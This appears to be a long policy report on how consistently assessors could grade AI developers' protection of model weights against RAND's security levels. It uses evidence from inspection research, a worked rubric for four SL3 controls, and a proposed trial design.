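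The county has kept the programme, with joint inspections every month or two, but it then introduced public ratings for restaurants. According to Ho and Elias, inspectors began to cite fewer critical violations once the ratings were in place. Independent observers, who did not share their findings with the restaurants, found no appreciable improvement in food handling. Inspectors seem to have become more lenient when their verdicts had public consequences. Assessors of AI developers could do the same, however well they had trained together, if a security level came to decide whether a company may release a model.

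### Training before and during the job

Nearly every assessment programme trains its assessors, but there is little evidence on how well this works. In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, Ho and Sherman (2017) reviewed research on making officials' decisions better and more consistent, and found virtually no systematic evidence about the effects of training people before they start work.

The evidence on on-the-job training is better, though much of it comes from medicine. Reviews of continuing education for doctors found small improvements in their performance. The most effective courses were longer and interactive, combined several methods and taught small groups from a single discipline. Such courses resemble the weekly meetings in King County more than a lecture on the text of a standard.

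Lectures may fail because people can accept the same definition and still apply it differently. In calibration, assessors practise applying it by working through the same example cases. If a trainer shows ten assessors the same access logs and asks for verdicts, those who would accept quarterly reviews as "frequent" discover that others would not, and they can settle the point before it affects a real company.

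Wunder and colleagues' experiment on scoring software flaws indirectly supports training assessors on worked examples. The best predictor of success was knowing the official answers to other tricky cases. People who knew those answers may also have been more careful in general, so the result doesn't prove that teaching the answers would help. A proper test would randomly assign assessors either to practise on worked examples or only to read the standard. Both groups would then judge new cases, because people can memorise answers without learning to judge cases they haven't seen.

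### Averaging, discussion and adjudication

Unlike training, which is meant to change each assessor's judgement, a second opinion is meant to offset individual errors. If assessors score companies on a scale and their errors are independent, one assessor's score that is too high will often offset another's that is too low.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the benefit. If r is the reliability of one assessor, meaning the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between companies, the reliability of the average of k assessors is:

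k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one assessor's scores have a reliability of 0.5, half of their variation reflects real differences and half is error. Averaging the scores of three such assessors leaves the real part unchanged but divides the error by three, which raises the reliability to (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. Ten assessors raise it only to 0.91, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

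The formula fails if assessors make the same errors. Suppose half of each assessor's error is a bias they all share about particular companies, perhaps because they all trust well-written policies. They will then agree with one another more, which makes their reliability look better than it is.

| Assessors averaged | Real share of variation, errors independent | Apparent reliability, half the error shared | Real share of variation, half the error shared |
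|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

With ten assessors, the apparent reliability is 0.97, but about a third of the variation in the average is still error. Hiring more assessors from the same firm would not remove that error. Adding an assessor from a different background might, though it would probably lower the measured agreement at first.

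The formula also fails when one assessor sways the others. If three assessors meet before scoring and two of them adopt the lead assessor's view, the average is the lead's score. Its reliability is still 0.5, even though the three recorded scores match perfectly. Assessors should therefore record their own verdicts before they talk.

For met-or-unmet verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. If each of three assessors independently gives the right verdict 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a control is so confusing that each assessor is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Two of the Scope questions in Wunder and colleagues' experiment came close to this. In such cases, only a clearer definition or better training would help.

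Discussion lets assessors exchange evidence as well as opinions. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) measured the effect of discussion in a sample of about 50 Australian nursing homes. An independent rater, who was an experienced nurse, visited each home at the same time as a government team of two or three inspectors. The rater and the team did not discuss the home's performance until each had rated it against 31 standards as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They then compared notes.

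The lone rater and the team already agreed closely before they talked. The reliability of a home's total score was 0.93 before the discussion, rose to 0.96 after it, and stayed there after the inspectors had heard the home's response. About half the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the other half because they interpreted a standard differently. The lone rater admitted to missing something vital more often than the team did, which suggests that the discussion corrected mistakes and did more than produce a compromise.

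Adjudication gives the final decision to a third person when two assessors disagree. It always produces a verdict, but it can't catch errors on which the assessors agree. If each is independently right 80% of the time, both are wrong on 4% of controls, and those cases never reach the adjudicator. Adjudicators also have their own levels of strictness, but a single adjudicator would at least be equally strict with every developer.

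Outside advice that an official can ignore may achieve less. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* reports a field experiment in which 336 scientific experts agreed to comment on US patent applications. The effects on patent examiners were weaker and the costs higher than expected. Science relies on second opinions in the form of peer review, but Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found only limited causal research on how peer review works.

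### Language models as assessors

A language model could give a cheap second opinion. It can read every policy and log that a developer supplies, so it may not need to sample them. An assessment firm could also set up the model to give nearly the same verdict every time it receives the same files, whereas Wunder and colleagues' participants changed 43% of their severity ratings after nine months.

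Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. A model that treats a written policy as proof that staff follow it could pass the same negligent developer a hundred times out of a hundred. Averaging those verdicts would not help, because they share the same error. The card scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tested were also automatic, and all missed the same two dangerous flaws in the shop's login pages.

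No published study appears to have compared language models with experts on RAND's controls. A useful study would separately measure how often a model repeats its own verdict, how often it matches a verdict that experts have settled by thorough investigation, and how often two experts agree with each other. Without the last figure, readers could not tell whether a model that agrees with one expert 75% of the time is doing poorly or as well as another expert would. The study would also vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the evidence, since a model that always gives the same verdict under one set of instructions may give a different one under another.

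It would help to report results for precise and vague controls separately, because a model could be good at checking whether a log contains weekly scans and bad at deciding whether a red team's funding is "substantial". If the model matched the experts on 60 of 100 vague controls, a rough 95% interval would run from 50% to 70%, so it might be doing no better than a coin toss.

Developers could also adapt to an AI assessor more easily than to a human one. If a developer can run the same model on its own documents, it can keep rewriting them until they pass. It is harder to prepare for a person who visits the data centre.

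### When precision makes verdicts worse

The main objection to precise criteria is that assessors can end up agreeing on the wrong thing, as with the contractor that scans every two years. Lawyers have long debated this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule specifies an action, such as installing updates within seven days, while a standard sets a goal, such as keeping software secure, and leaves the means open. People usually defend rules because everyone can apply them alike, and standards because they fit unforeseen cases.

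Some legal scholars reply that rules are less certain than they look. Braithwaite and Braithwaite note that where the speed limit is 60, police may ignore anyone driving below about 65, unless the driver is rude or the police want an excuse to search the car. The police are then enforcing a vague, unwritten rule instead of the exact printed one.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite's nursing-home study is a striking challenge to the case for rules. The 31 Australian standards were so broad that critics dismissed them as empty, and the researchers themselves had doubted that anyone could rate them consistently. One asked for a "homelike environment", yet the team and the independent rater agreed about it in 88% of homes before discussion and 94% after it. American inspectors had over 500 federal rules by 1986, and most checked more than a thousand once state rules were included. They agreed much less:

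| American study | Homes | Time between the two teams' visits | Overlap in the problems they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, state and federal teams | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all problems |
| Tennessee, two state teams | 21 | One day | 25% of the first team's problems |
| New York and Massachusetts, state and independent teams | 13 | None | 58% of all problems |

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the American figures cover only the problems that inspectors cited, while the Australian ones cover every rating, including the easy passes. Agreement on failures can be much lower than agreement overall. In the original example of 100 controls, assessors A and B agreed on 85% of their verdicts but on only 25% of their failures. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this objection by reporting that Australian raters agreed about as well on poor ratings as on good ones. Some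 disagreement could also arise because a home can change in the month between visits. But homes usually fix problems after an inspection, and in both Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more problems than the first.

The studies show that detailed rules don't guarantee agreement. They don't prove that vague standards produce more of it, since the two countries also differed in their inspectors, homes and methods. Ho and Sherman cite evidence that rules narrowed differences between judges in criminal sentencing, and other evidence that complicated rules widened differences between officials.

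Braithwaite and Braithwaite have a plausible explanation, based on watching 59 Australian and 44 American inspections. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors first decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. For the same problem, one inspector might cite one rule and another three. One team marked every dietary rule as met because the home's food problems were too serious to investigate in the time allowed. The team left them for a dietician, who came two weeks later and found that the home was breaking many of the rules.

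When instructions are precise, managers also know what to prepare. If inspectors count the residents who attend activities, a nursing home can wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. "You can fool most inspectors on most standards with paper compliance," one administrator said. In a New York study, an inspector was supposed to judge from the records whether a patient's bedsore was improving. She watched staff care for the patient instead and found that it was getting worse. She was right, but her finding lowered the agreement between inspectors, and the evaluators recorded her as a source of inconsistency because she had done more than the instructions required.

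RAND's lists have the weaknesses of both systems, because they are long and much of their wording is vague. SL3 has 106 controls, one of which incorporates NIST SP 800-171. If assessors use that standard's determination statements, they have 425 items to judge in all, far more than the 31 Australian standards. Many of the other 105 controls are as vague as "homelike".

The Australian solution of keeping only a few broad goals may not work for security. A nursing-home inspector can ask residents whether the home respects their privacy, but a security assessor has no comparable way to find out whether a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service. Assessors given only a goal would therefore fall back on their own opinions, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about what would stop the most capable attackers.

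Precise criteria also go out of date. RAND's password rules already have, and defence contractors must still meet a version of SP 800-171 that NIST replaced in 2024. Keeping the values in a separate document, as the Defense Department did with its memo, makes them easier to update, but someone still has to do it, and assessors have to know which version applies.

### Keeping judgement but recording it

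A standard can set numbers for the countable parts of a control, as RAND did with its yearly security review, and leave the rest to judgement. If it set a minimum interval for scans, assessors would still judge whether the scans cover the right machines. The Defense Department's suggestion of acceptable ranges would work similarly.

Where judgement remains, assessors can write down what they relied on. Australian inspection teams listed the good and bad points they had found under each of the 31 standards and agreed on a rating from that list. If a home appealed against enforcement action, a review panel received the worksheets. A written record lets a second assessor see whether the first had different evidence, read the control differently or demanded more before marking it as met, though it doesn't make the verdict right. It also makes it harder to mark a control as met without checking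 it.

Justifying every verdict in writing takes considerable work. Until 1990, Australian inspectors had to send each nursing home a written justification for every rating, and reports often ran to more than 50 typed pages. The government then let them group the standards under seven objectives, which cut the reports to about ten pages, and the detail stayed in the worksheets. An SL3 assessment would have more than three times as many verdicts to explain. Assessors could keep that manageable by recording only the measured value for controls that specify a number and writing out their reasons for the rest.

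## A worked rubric for four of RAND's recommendations

A rubric is a written guide to the evidence needed for each verdict. RAND's security levels don't have one, though specialists have begun to make parts of them more precise.

### Two attempts in 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the SL5 Task Force's first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's highest level. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for values such as time intervals. The draft fills in some and leaves each organisation to choose the rest.

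| Subject | RAND's 2024 report | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Independent defences | Eight independent security layers | At least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites |
| Inspecting devices for tampering | "Frequently (e.g., weekly)" | Before first use and "periodically thereafter" |
| Data leaving the protected area | At most 50 gigabytes a month from a completely isolated network | A physical limit that each developer works out for itself |
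| Repeat screening of staff with access to weights | Every six months, from SL3 upwards | Every 13 months for the most sensitive posts |

The rule on encryption devices is much easier to grade than RAND's eight layers. An assessor can count the devices and check who made them, and Thiergart and colleagues specify that "different suppliers" means different manufacturers. Two manufacturers might still buy the same faulty chip, but assessors would agree on the verdict. The rule covers only the links between sites, so it doesn't help an assessor count the other layers.

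The draft is less exact than RAND on inspections and data limits. One reason to leave the data limit open is that the right figure depends on the size of the model. RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model but 6% of a ten-terabyte one. Thiergart and colleagues list the right limit among their open questions.

RAND's report and the draft SL5 standard give conflicting intervals for rescreening staff. A developer that rescreens its most trusted staff every 13 months would follow the draft but exceed an interval that RAND recommends at SL3. The draft also calls for continuous monitoring of these staff, which may make up for the longer gap. Assessors using the same document would agree with each other but disagree with those using the other.

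RAND's July 2026 report on the techniques behind AI models is similarly mixed. It describes its framework as descriptive, and RAND's online summary calls it "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework is meant to set out what a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a technique from a certain class of attacker. One control describes how to inspect sensitive devices, including checks for hidden radios, storage and keyloggers (devices that record typing), but gives no interval beyond "periodically". By contrast, the 2024 report's SL3 control on device sweeps gives an example interval but no method.

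Neither document appears to contain procedures for assessors or figures on how often assessors agree. RAND does describe some disagreements among the 20 experts it consulted for the 2026 report. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection was worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence work considered it essential. RAND's scoring could hide such disagreements. RAND says the experts gave yes-or-no ratings of whether each attack was feasible, which it combined into a score from 1 to 5. If the experts split evenly, the attack would presumably score about 3, which a reader could mistake for agreement that it is moderately feasible.

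The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* gives steps for auditing AI companies, though not against RAND's levels. One step is to confirm that the company has policies on model assurance and tracks their versions. The guidelines also tell auditors to "apply professional judgment" and adapt the procedures to current practice, so two auditors could still follow them differently.

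### Rules for all four controls

The rubric below is an original illustration that is untested and has no official standing. Some of its numbers come from RAND's examples and the rest are invented. It covers four SL3 controls, which two hypothetical assessors, A and B, examine at the same developer. Using RAND's text alone, A passes the developer on all four controls and B fails it on all four.

For each control, the assessor marks a list of determination statements true or false, like those in NIST's guide for assessors. If the developer can't produce evidence for a statement, the assessor marks it false, even if it is probably true. Without this rule, one assessor could accept a manager's word where another insists on a log. The assessor then judges the control "met", "partly met" or "not met", and only "met" counts towards SL3.

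### Very frequent software updates

The developer takes ten days after release to install critical security updates on its production systems, the machines that run its live services. RAND recommends keeping software "aggressively up to date", and its example for critical updates on these systems is seven days. Assessor A reads the seven days as an illustration and passes the developer, because ten days is less than half the 21 days in RAND's SL2 example. Assessor B reads the seven days as a limit and fails the developer.

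A's reading creates a problem elsewhere in the same control. RAND adds that a device should lose access whenever its software isn't up to date, and this part is not an example. Without a deadline, nobody can tell when to cut off access. The rubric therefore turns RAND's examples into limits:

- The developer's list of devices matches a scan of its network.
- It installs critical updates within seven days of release on production systems and within two days on personal devices.
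- A device that misses the deadline loses access until someone updates it.
- The same deadlines apply to firmware, the software built into hardware.

An update counts as critical if its maker calls it critical, or if it fixes a flaw that scores 9.0 or more in the US National Vulnerability Database. Assessors look up the published score instead of scoring the flaw themselves, because professionals often disagree when they score the same flaw.

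The main evidence is a year of records from the developer's update software. A computer can compare every installation date with the update's release date, so the assessor doesn't need to sample these records. But the records could be wrong, so the assessor also picks 30 machines at random from the network scan and checks each one directly. This check is likely to find false records only if they are widespread. If 10% of the machines have them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, but if only 2% do, the chance is about 45%.

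Both assessors should now give the developer "partly met", the verdict for finishing every update within 14 days. They might still disagree about whether a test server with a copy of live data counts as a production system, but one more line in the rubric could settle that.

### Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices

RAND recommends that someone "meticulously" sweep the premises "routinely (e.g., monthly)". Every month, guards walk through the developer's data centre and tick off the equipment they can see. Twice a year, a specialist firm opens the cabinets and searches for hidden transmitters. Assessor A passes the developer because it sweeps every month. Assessor B objects that only the specialist firm's sweeps are meticulous, and those happen just twice a year.

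The rubric prevents two half-measures from adding up to one control by defining a complete sweep. The definition borrows from RAND's 2026 description of device inspections:

- Staff search every room that holds weights or the keys that decrypt them.
- They open every cabinet and compare each attached device with an inventory.
- They scan for radio transmitters.
- They remove any device they can't identify and record what they did.
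- No more than 35 days pass between complete sweeps.

The assessor checks the dates of all the past year's sweeps and reads three randomly chosen reports in full. Checking the dates for only three months would be too weak, because if the developer had skipped three of its twelve monthly sweeps, an assessor who picked three months at random would miss all the gaps with probability 9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10, or about 38%.

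Sweep reports can't show how carefully staff searched, so the assessor, with a senior manager's permission, hides five harmless devices before a sweep. Staff pass if they find at least four. They will pass about 98% of the time if they have a 0.95 probability of finding each device, and about 19% of the time if that probability is 0.5.

Under the rubric, both assessors should mark this control "not met", because the developer makes only two complete sweeps a year. The hidden-device test still depends partly on the assessor's judgement, since a memory stick left on a desk is much easier to find than a transmitter inside a power supply. Assessors could make the test more consistent by all using the same devices and hiding places, as long as developers don't learn what they are.

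### An elite external red team

At SL3, RAND recommends an "extremely capable" outside team that can simulate the relevant attackers. These teams commonly, "although not necessarily", include people from groups like Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in software. Suppose the developer hires a firm whose founder used to work at Project Zero. She does a third of the testing, and four junior colleagues do the rest. Assessor A passes the team because of the founder's background, while Assessor B fails it because junior staff did most of the testing.

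The rubric grades the people who did the testing and ignores the firm's reputation:

- Nobody on the team has worked for the developer in the past two years.
- People with a proven record did at least half of the testing hours.
- The team tried at least three routes to the weights and reported how far it got on each.

A person has a proven record if software makers credit them with finding at least two serious, previously unreported flaws. Two successful test break-ins at well-defended organisations also count if the clients confirm them.

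The assessor checks every tester's timesheets and record, since there are only a few testers. The assessor also calls two former clients, chosen at random from a complete list for the past two years so that the firm can't pick satisfied ones.

Both assessors should now reach "partly met", because the founder did more than a quarter of the hours but less than half. This still takes more judgement than updates or sweeps, because assessors have to decide which flaws were "serious" and which clients were "well-defended". The record is also an imperfect measure of what RAND wants. Someone who is good at finding flaws in web browsers may not know how a criminal group would recruit an employee, and a former intelligence officer may know but have no record to show because the work was secret.

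### Two independent security layers

The developer keeps its weights on an isolated network and encrypts them with keys stored on a separate device. The network and the device have separate logins, but the same two administrators run both. Assessor A counts two independent layers, because a hacker who breaks into the network still needs the keys. Assessor B counts one, because either administrator could copy the weights and decrypt them. B has the better case, since SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees as well as outside hackers.

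It would be easy to ban shared administrators. It is much harder to decide what else the layers may share, because two layers at one company always have something in common, such as a building, a power supply or a chief executive. RAND wants independent layers partly as protection against "zero-days", flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. If both layers ran on the same operating system, one zero-day could open both, so the rubric has to cover software as well as people:

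- The developer names both layers and lists what each needs to keep attackers out.
- No person, account or machine can control both layers.
- The layers don't use the same operating system or encryption software.
- Testers who start with full control of either layer fail to get through the other within four weeks.

The assessor compares the complete lists of accounts and reads the designs and test reports. No sampling rule can cover every possible attack, so the testers try the routes they consider most promising, and nobody can say what share of the possible attacks those routes represent.

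Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of two layers. If the layers are independent, the chance of breaking both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they also share a component that the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking, and breaking it opens both layers, the total chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. An assessor who overlooked the shared component would underestimate the risk by a factor of about six.

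In practice, nobody knows these percentages, so assessors have to judge which shared components are dangerous. They should agree that this developer hasn't met the control, because the rubric bans shared administrators. But they could easily disagree about a developer whose two layers use different software from the same supplier. The draft SL5 standard's rule that the suppliers must differ could settle such cases, but it would bring a measure designed for SL5 into SL3. Assessors may also miss a shared component that the developer overlooked and left off the list.

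### Grades and equivalent measures

| Control | Met | Partly met | Not met | Example of an equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | All statements true | All critical updates installed within 14 days | Any critical update took longer, or the records can't show when staff installed it | Switching off the flawed feature before the deadline, if a test shows that the attack no longer works |
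| Sweeps | All statements true, and staff found four of the five hidden devices | Complete sweeps at most 92 days apart | Longer gaps, or no complete sweeps | Permanent sensors that pass the same hidden-device test every month |
| Red team | All statements true | Outside team, with a quarter to half of the hours from people with a proven record | A smaller share, or a team that isn't independent | A team with no public record that breaks into a practice network built to resist ordinary testers |
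| Layers | All statements true | Layers share nothing on the banned list, but testers attacked only one | Layers share something on the banned list, or testers got through | For shared administrators, a technical block on either layer that stops anyone acting without a second person's approval |

A developer that wants credit for a measure other than the one RAND recommends has to name the attacks that RAND's control guards against, using RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights. It then has to show that its own measure stops them at least as well as RAND's control does. Two assessors decide separately whether it has done so, and the measure counts only if both say yes.

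This rule favours caution over flexibility. Suppose the assessors err independently. If each would wrongly reject a good substitute 20% of the time, the developer would lose credit for it 36% of the time. But if each would wrongly accept a bad one 20% of the time, both would do so only 4% of the time. That is probably a good trade for valuable files, though it would disadvantage developers with unusual systems.

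### Who would set the numbers

Someone with authority would have to replace the invented numbers. RAND is unlikely to do this, because it says its lists are not a standard. NIST is a more promising candidate because it is writing overlays on SP 800-53 for AI systems, which cover model weights among other components, according to its project description. NIST could set the intervals itself or leave blanks for a government customer to fill in, as it did in its standard for contractors.

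Developers know best what their systems can tolerate, but each of them would benefit from a lenient threshold. The SL5 Task Force has similar expertise, since its technical groups include security engineers from the leading developers, but its draft covers only SL5. A government that relied on the verdicts would have more reason to be strict, although it might set deadlines that no developer could meet. Whoever sets the thresholds should publish the reasons for each one and a date for reviewing it, so that assessors can tell whether it is out of date.

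Once a recommendation includes a fixed number, assessors can grade it consistently even if the number is wrong. If criminal groups start to exploit new flaws on day 3, deadlines of seven and ten days are both too slow. If they start on day 8, only the seven-day deadline is fast enough. If they start on day 30, both are fast enough, and the shorter deadline only gives engineers less time to check that an update won't break a live service. Assessors would agree equally well under either deadline in all three cases, so whoever sets the deadline would need data on how quickly attackers act and how often hurried updates cause failures.

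### A trial of the rubric

A trial could test whether assessors agree more when they use the rubric than when they use RAND's text. Researchers would write 24 evidence files, each containing an invented developer's policies, logs, interview notes and test reports. About half of the controls in the files should be met, because agreement statistics are hard to interpret when nearly all the results are passes.

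Sixteen experienced assessors, in four groups of four, would then grade the four controls in every file, using the same three verdicts throughout.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files 1–12 with RAND's text | Files 13–24 with the rubric |
| 2 | Files 13–24 with RAND's text | Files 1–12 with the rubric |
| 3 | Files 1–12 with the rubric | Files 13–24 with RAND's text |
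| 4 | Files 13–24 with the rubric | Files 1–12 with RAND's text |

No assessor grades the same file twice, so none can repeat a remembered verdict. Each file still gets eight verdicts per control with RAND's text and eight with the rubric. However, groups 3 and 4 use the rubric first and may keep treating seven days as a limit when they move on to RAND's text, which would make RAND's text look more reliable than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing the groups on the first session alone.

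Assessors should also have the same amount of time per file whichever document they use. If they had more time when using the rubric, that could explain any improvement.

The main statistic would be the chance that two randomly chosen assessors disagree about whether a control is met. "Partly met" would count as a failure, because a partly met control doesn't count towards the level. If six of the eight assessors pass a control and two fail it, 12 of the 28 possible pairs disagree, or 43%. For each control, researchers would average this figure over the 24 files and publish it with the underlying counts and a chance-corrected statistic.

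They should also fix the threshold for success before anyone grades a file. They could reasonably count the rubric as a success on a control if it cuts disagreement by at least 15 percentage points and the 95% interval for the cut excludes zero. If the cut varies between files with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval from 24 files would extend about 8 points (1.96 × 20/√24) on either side of the estimate. The trial could therefore detect a cut of 15 points but would probably miss one of 5. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because a different set of 16 assessors would also give different results.

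The rubric should help most with updates and least with independent layers. If it helped equally with both, researchers should look closely at how assessors judged the layers, because they might have ticked off the banned items and stopped thinking about what else the layers share.

### Checking that the verdicts are right

If a rubric required assessors to fail everyone, they would agree perfectly, so the trial also needs a test of validity. Researchers could plant two weaknesses in half of the files. Following the rubric would lead assessors towards one, such as a server that appears in the network scan but not in the update records. The rubric wouldn't cover the other, such as an engineer's remark in an interview that he copied part of the weights to his laptop. Assessors would have space on the form to report anything else that worried them.

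With the rubric, assessors should find more of the weaknesses it points to. It matters more whether they miss other weaknesses because they are concentrating on the list. Each assessor would see six files with planted weaknesses under each document, giving 96 chances to find each kind. If assessors find about 60% of them, the 95% interval for the difference between the documents would be roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points. The trial could then rule out a loss of 15 points, but not one of 5. Detecting a loss half as large would take about four times as many chances.

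The files without planted weaknesses would show how often assessors raise false alarms. An assessor who reported a problem in every file would find every planted weakness, but those reports would not help anyone tell the files with weaknesses from the files without them.

Independent layers need a different check, because researchers can't make two layers independent just by writing that they are. They could build the layers on a test network and pay an expert team to attack them before the trial. If the team got through, assessors who had passed the layers would be wrong, but if it failed, the right answer would remain somewhat uncertain.

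### Whether outside evaluators could take part

A trial using written files doesn't test how assessors gather evidence, so a second trial should take place at a real developer. Two teams would visit separately within a few weeks of each other, apply the rubric, and compare verdicts only after both had finished. This trial would be especially useful if developers otherwise certified themselves. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance.

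Few outsiders have enough access to a developer to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted outside evaluators in late 2026, and these evaluators would be natural candidates if their remit covers the security of weights. It may not, because an evaluator can study how a model behaves without seeing an update log, a sweep report or a list of administrators. Before a trial, each developer would have to confirm in writing that its evaluators may inspect these records. It would also have to let two teams work independently and publish how often they disagreed.

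A developer could have a good reason to refuse, because RAND recommends treating details of the weight security system as sensitive at SL4, and each extra person who knows them is someone else a thief could bribe or hack. The developer could remove the names of machines and rooms from the records of updates and sweeps, and assessors could still grade them. That wouldn't work for independent layers, because assessors have to see how the two systems connect. They could instead examine the designs on the developer's premises, take no copies away, and publish only their verdicts.
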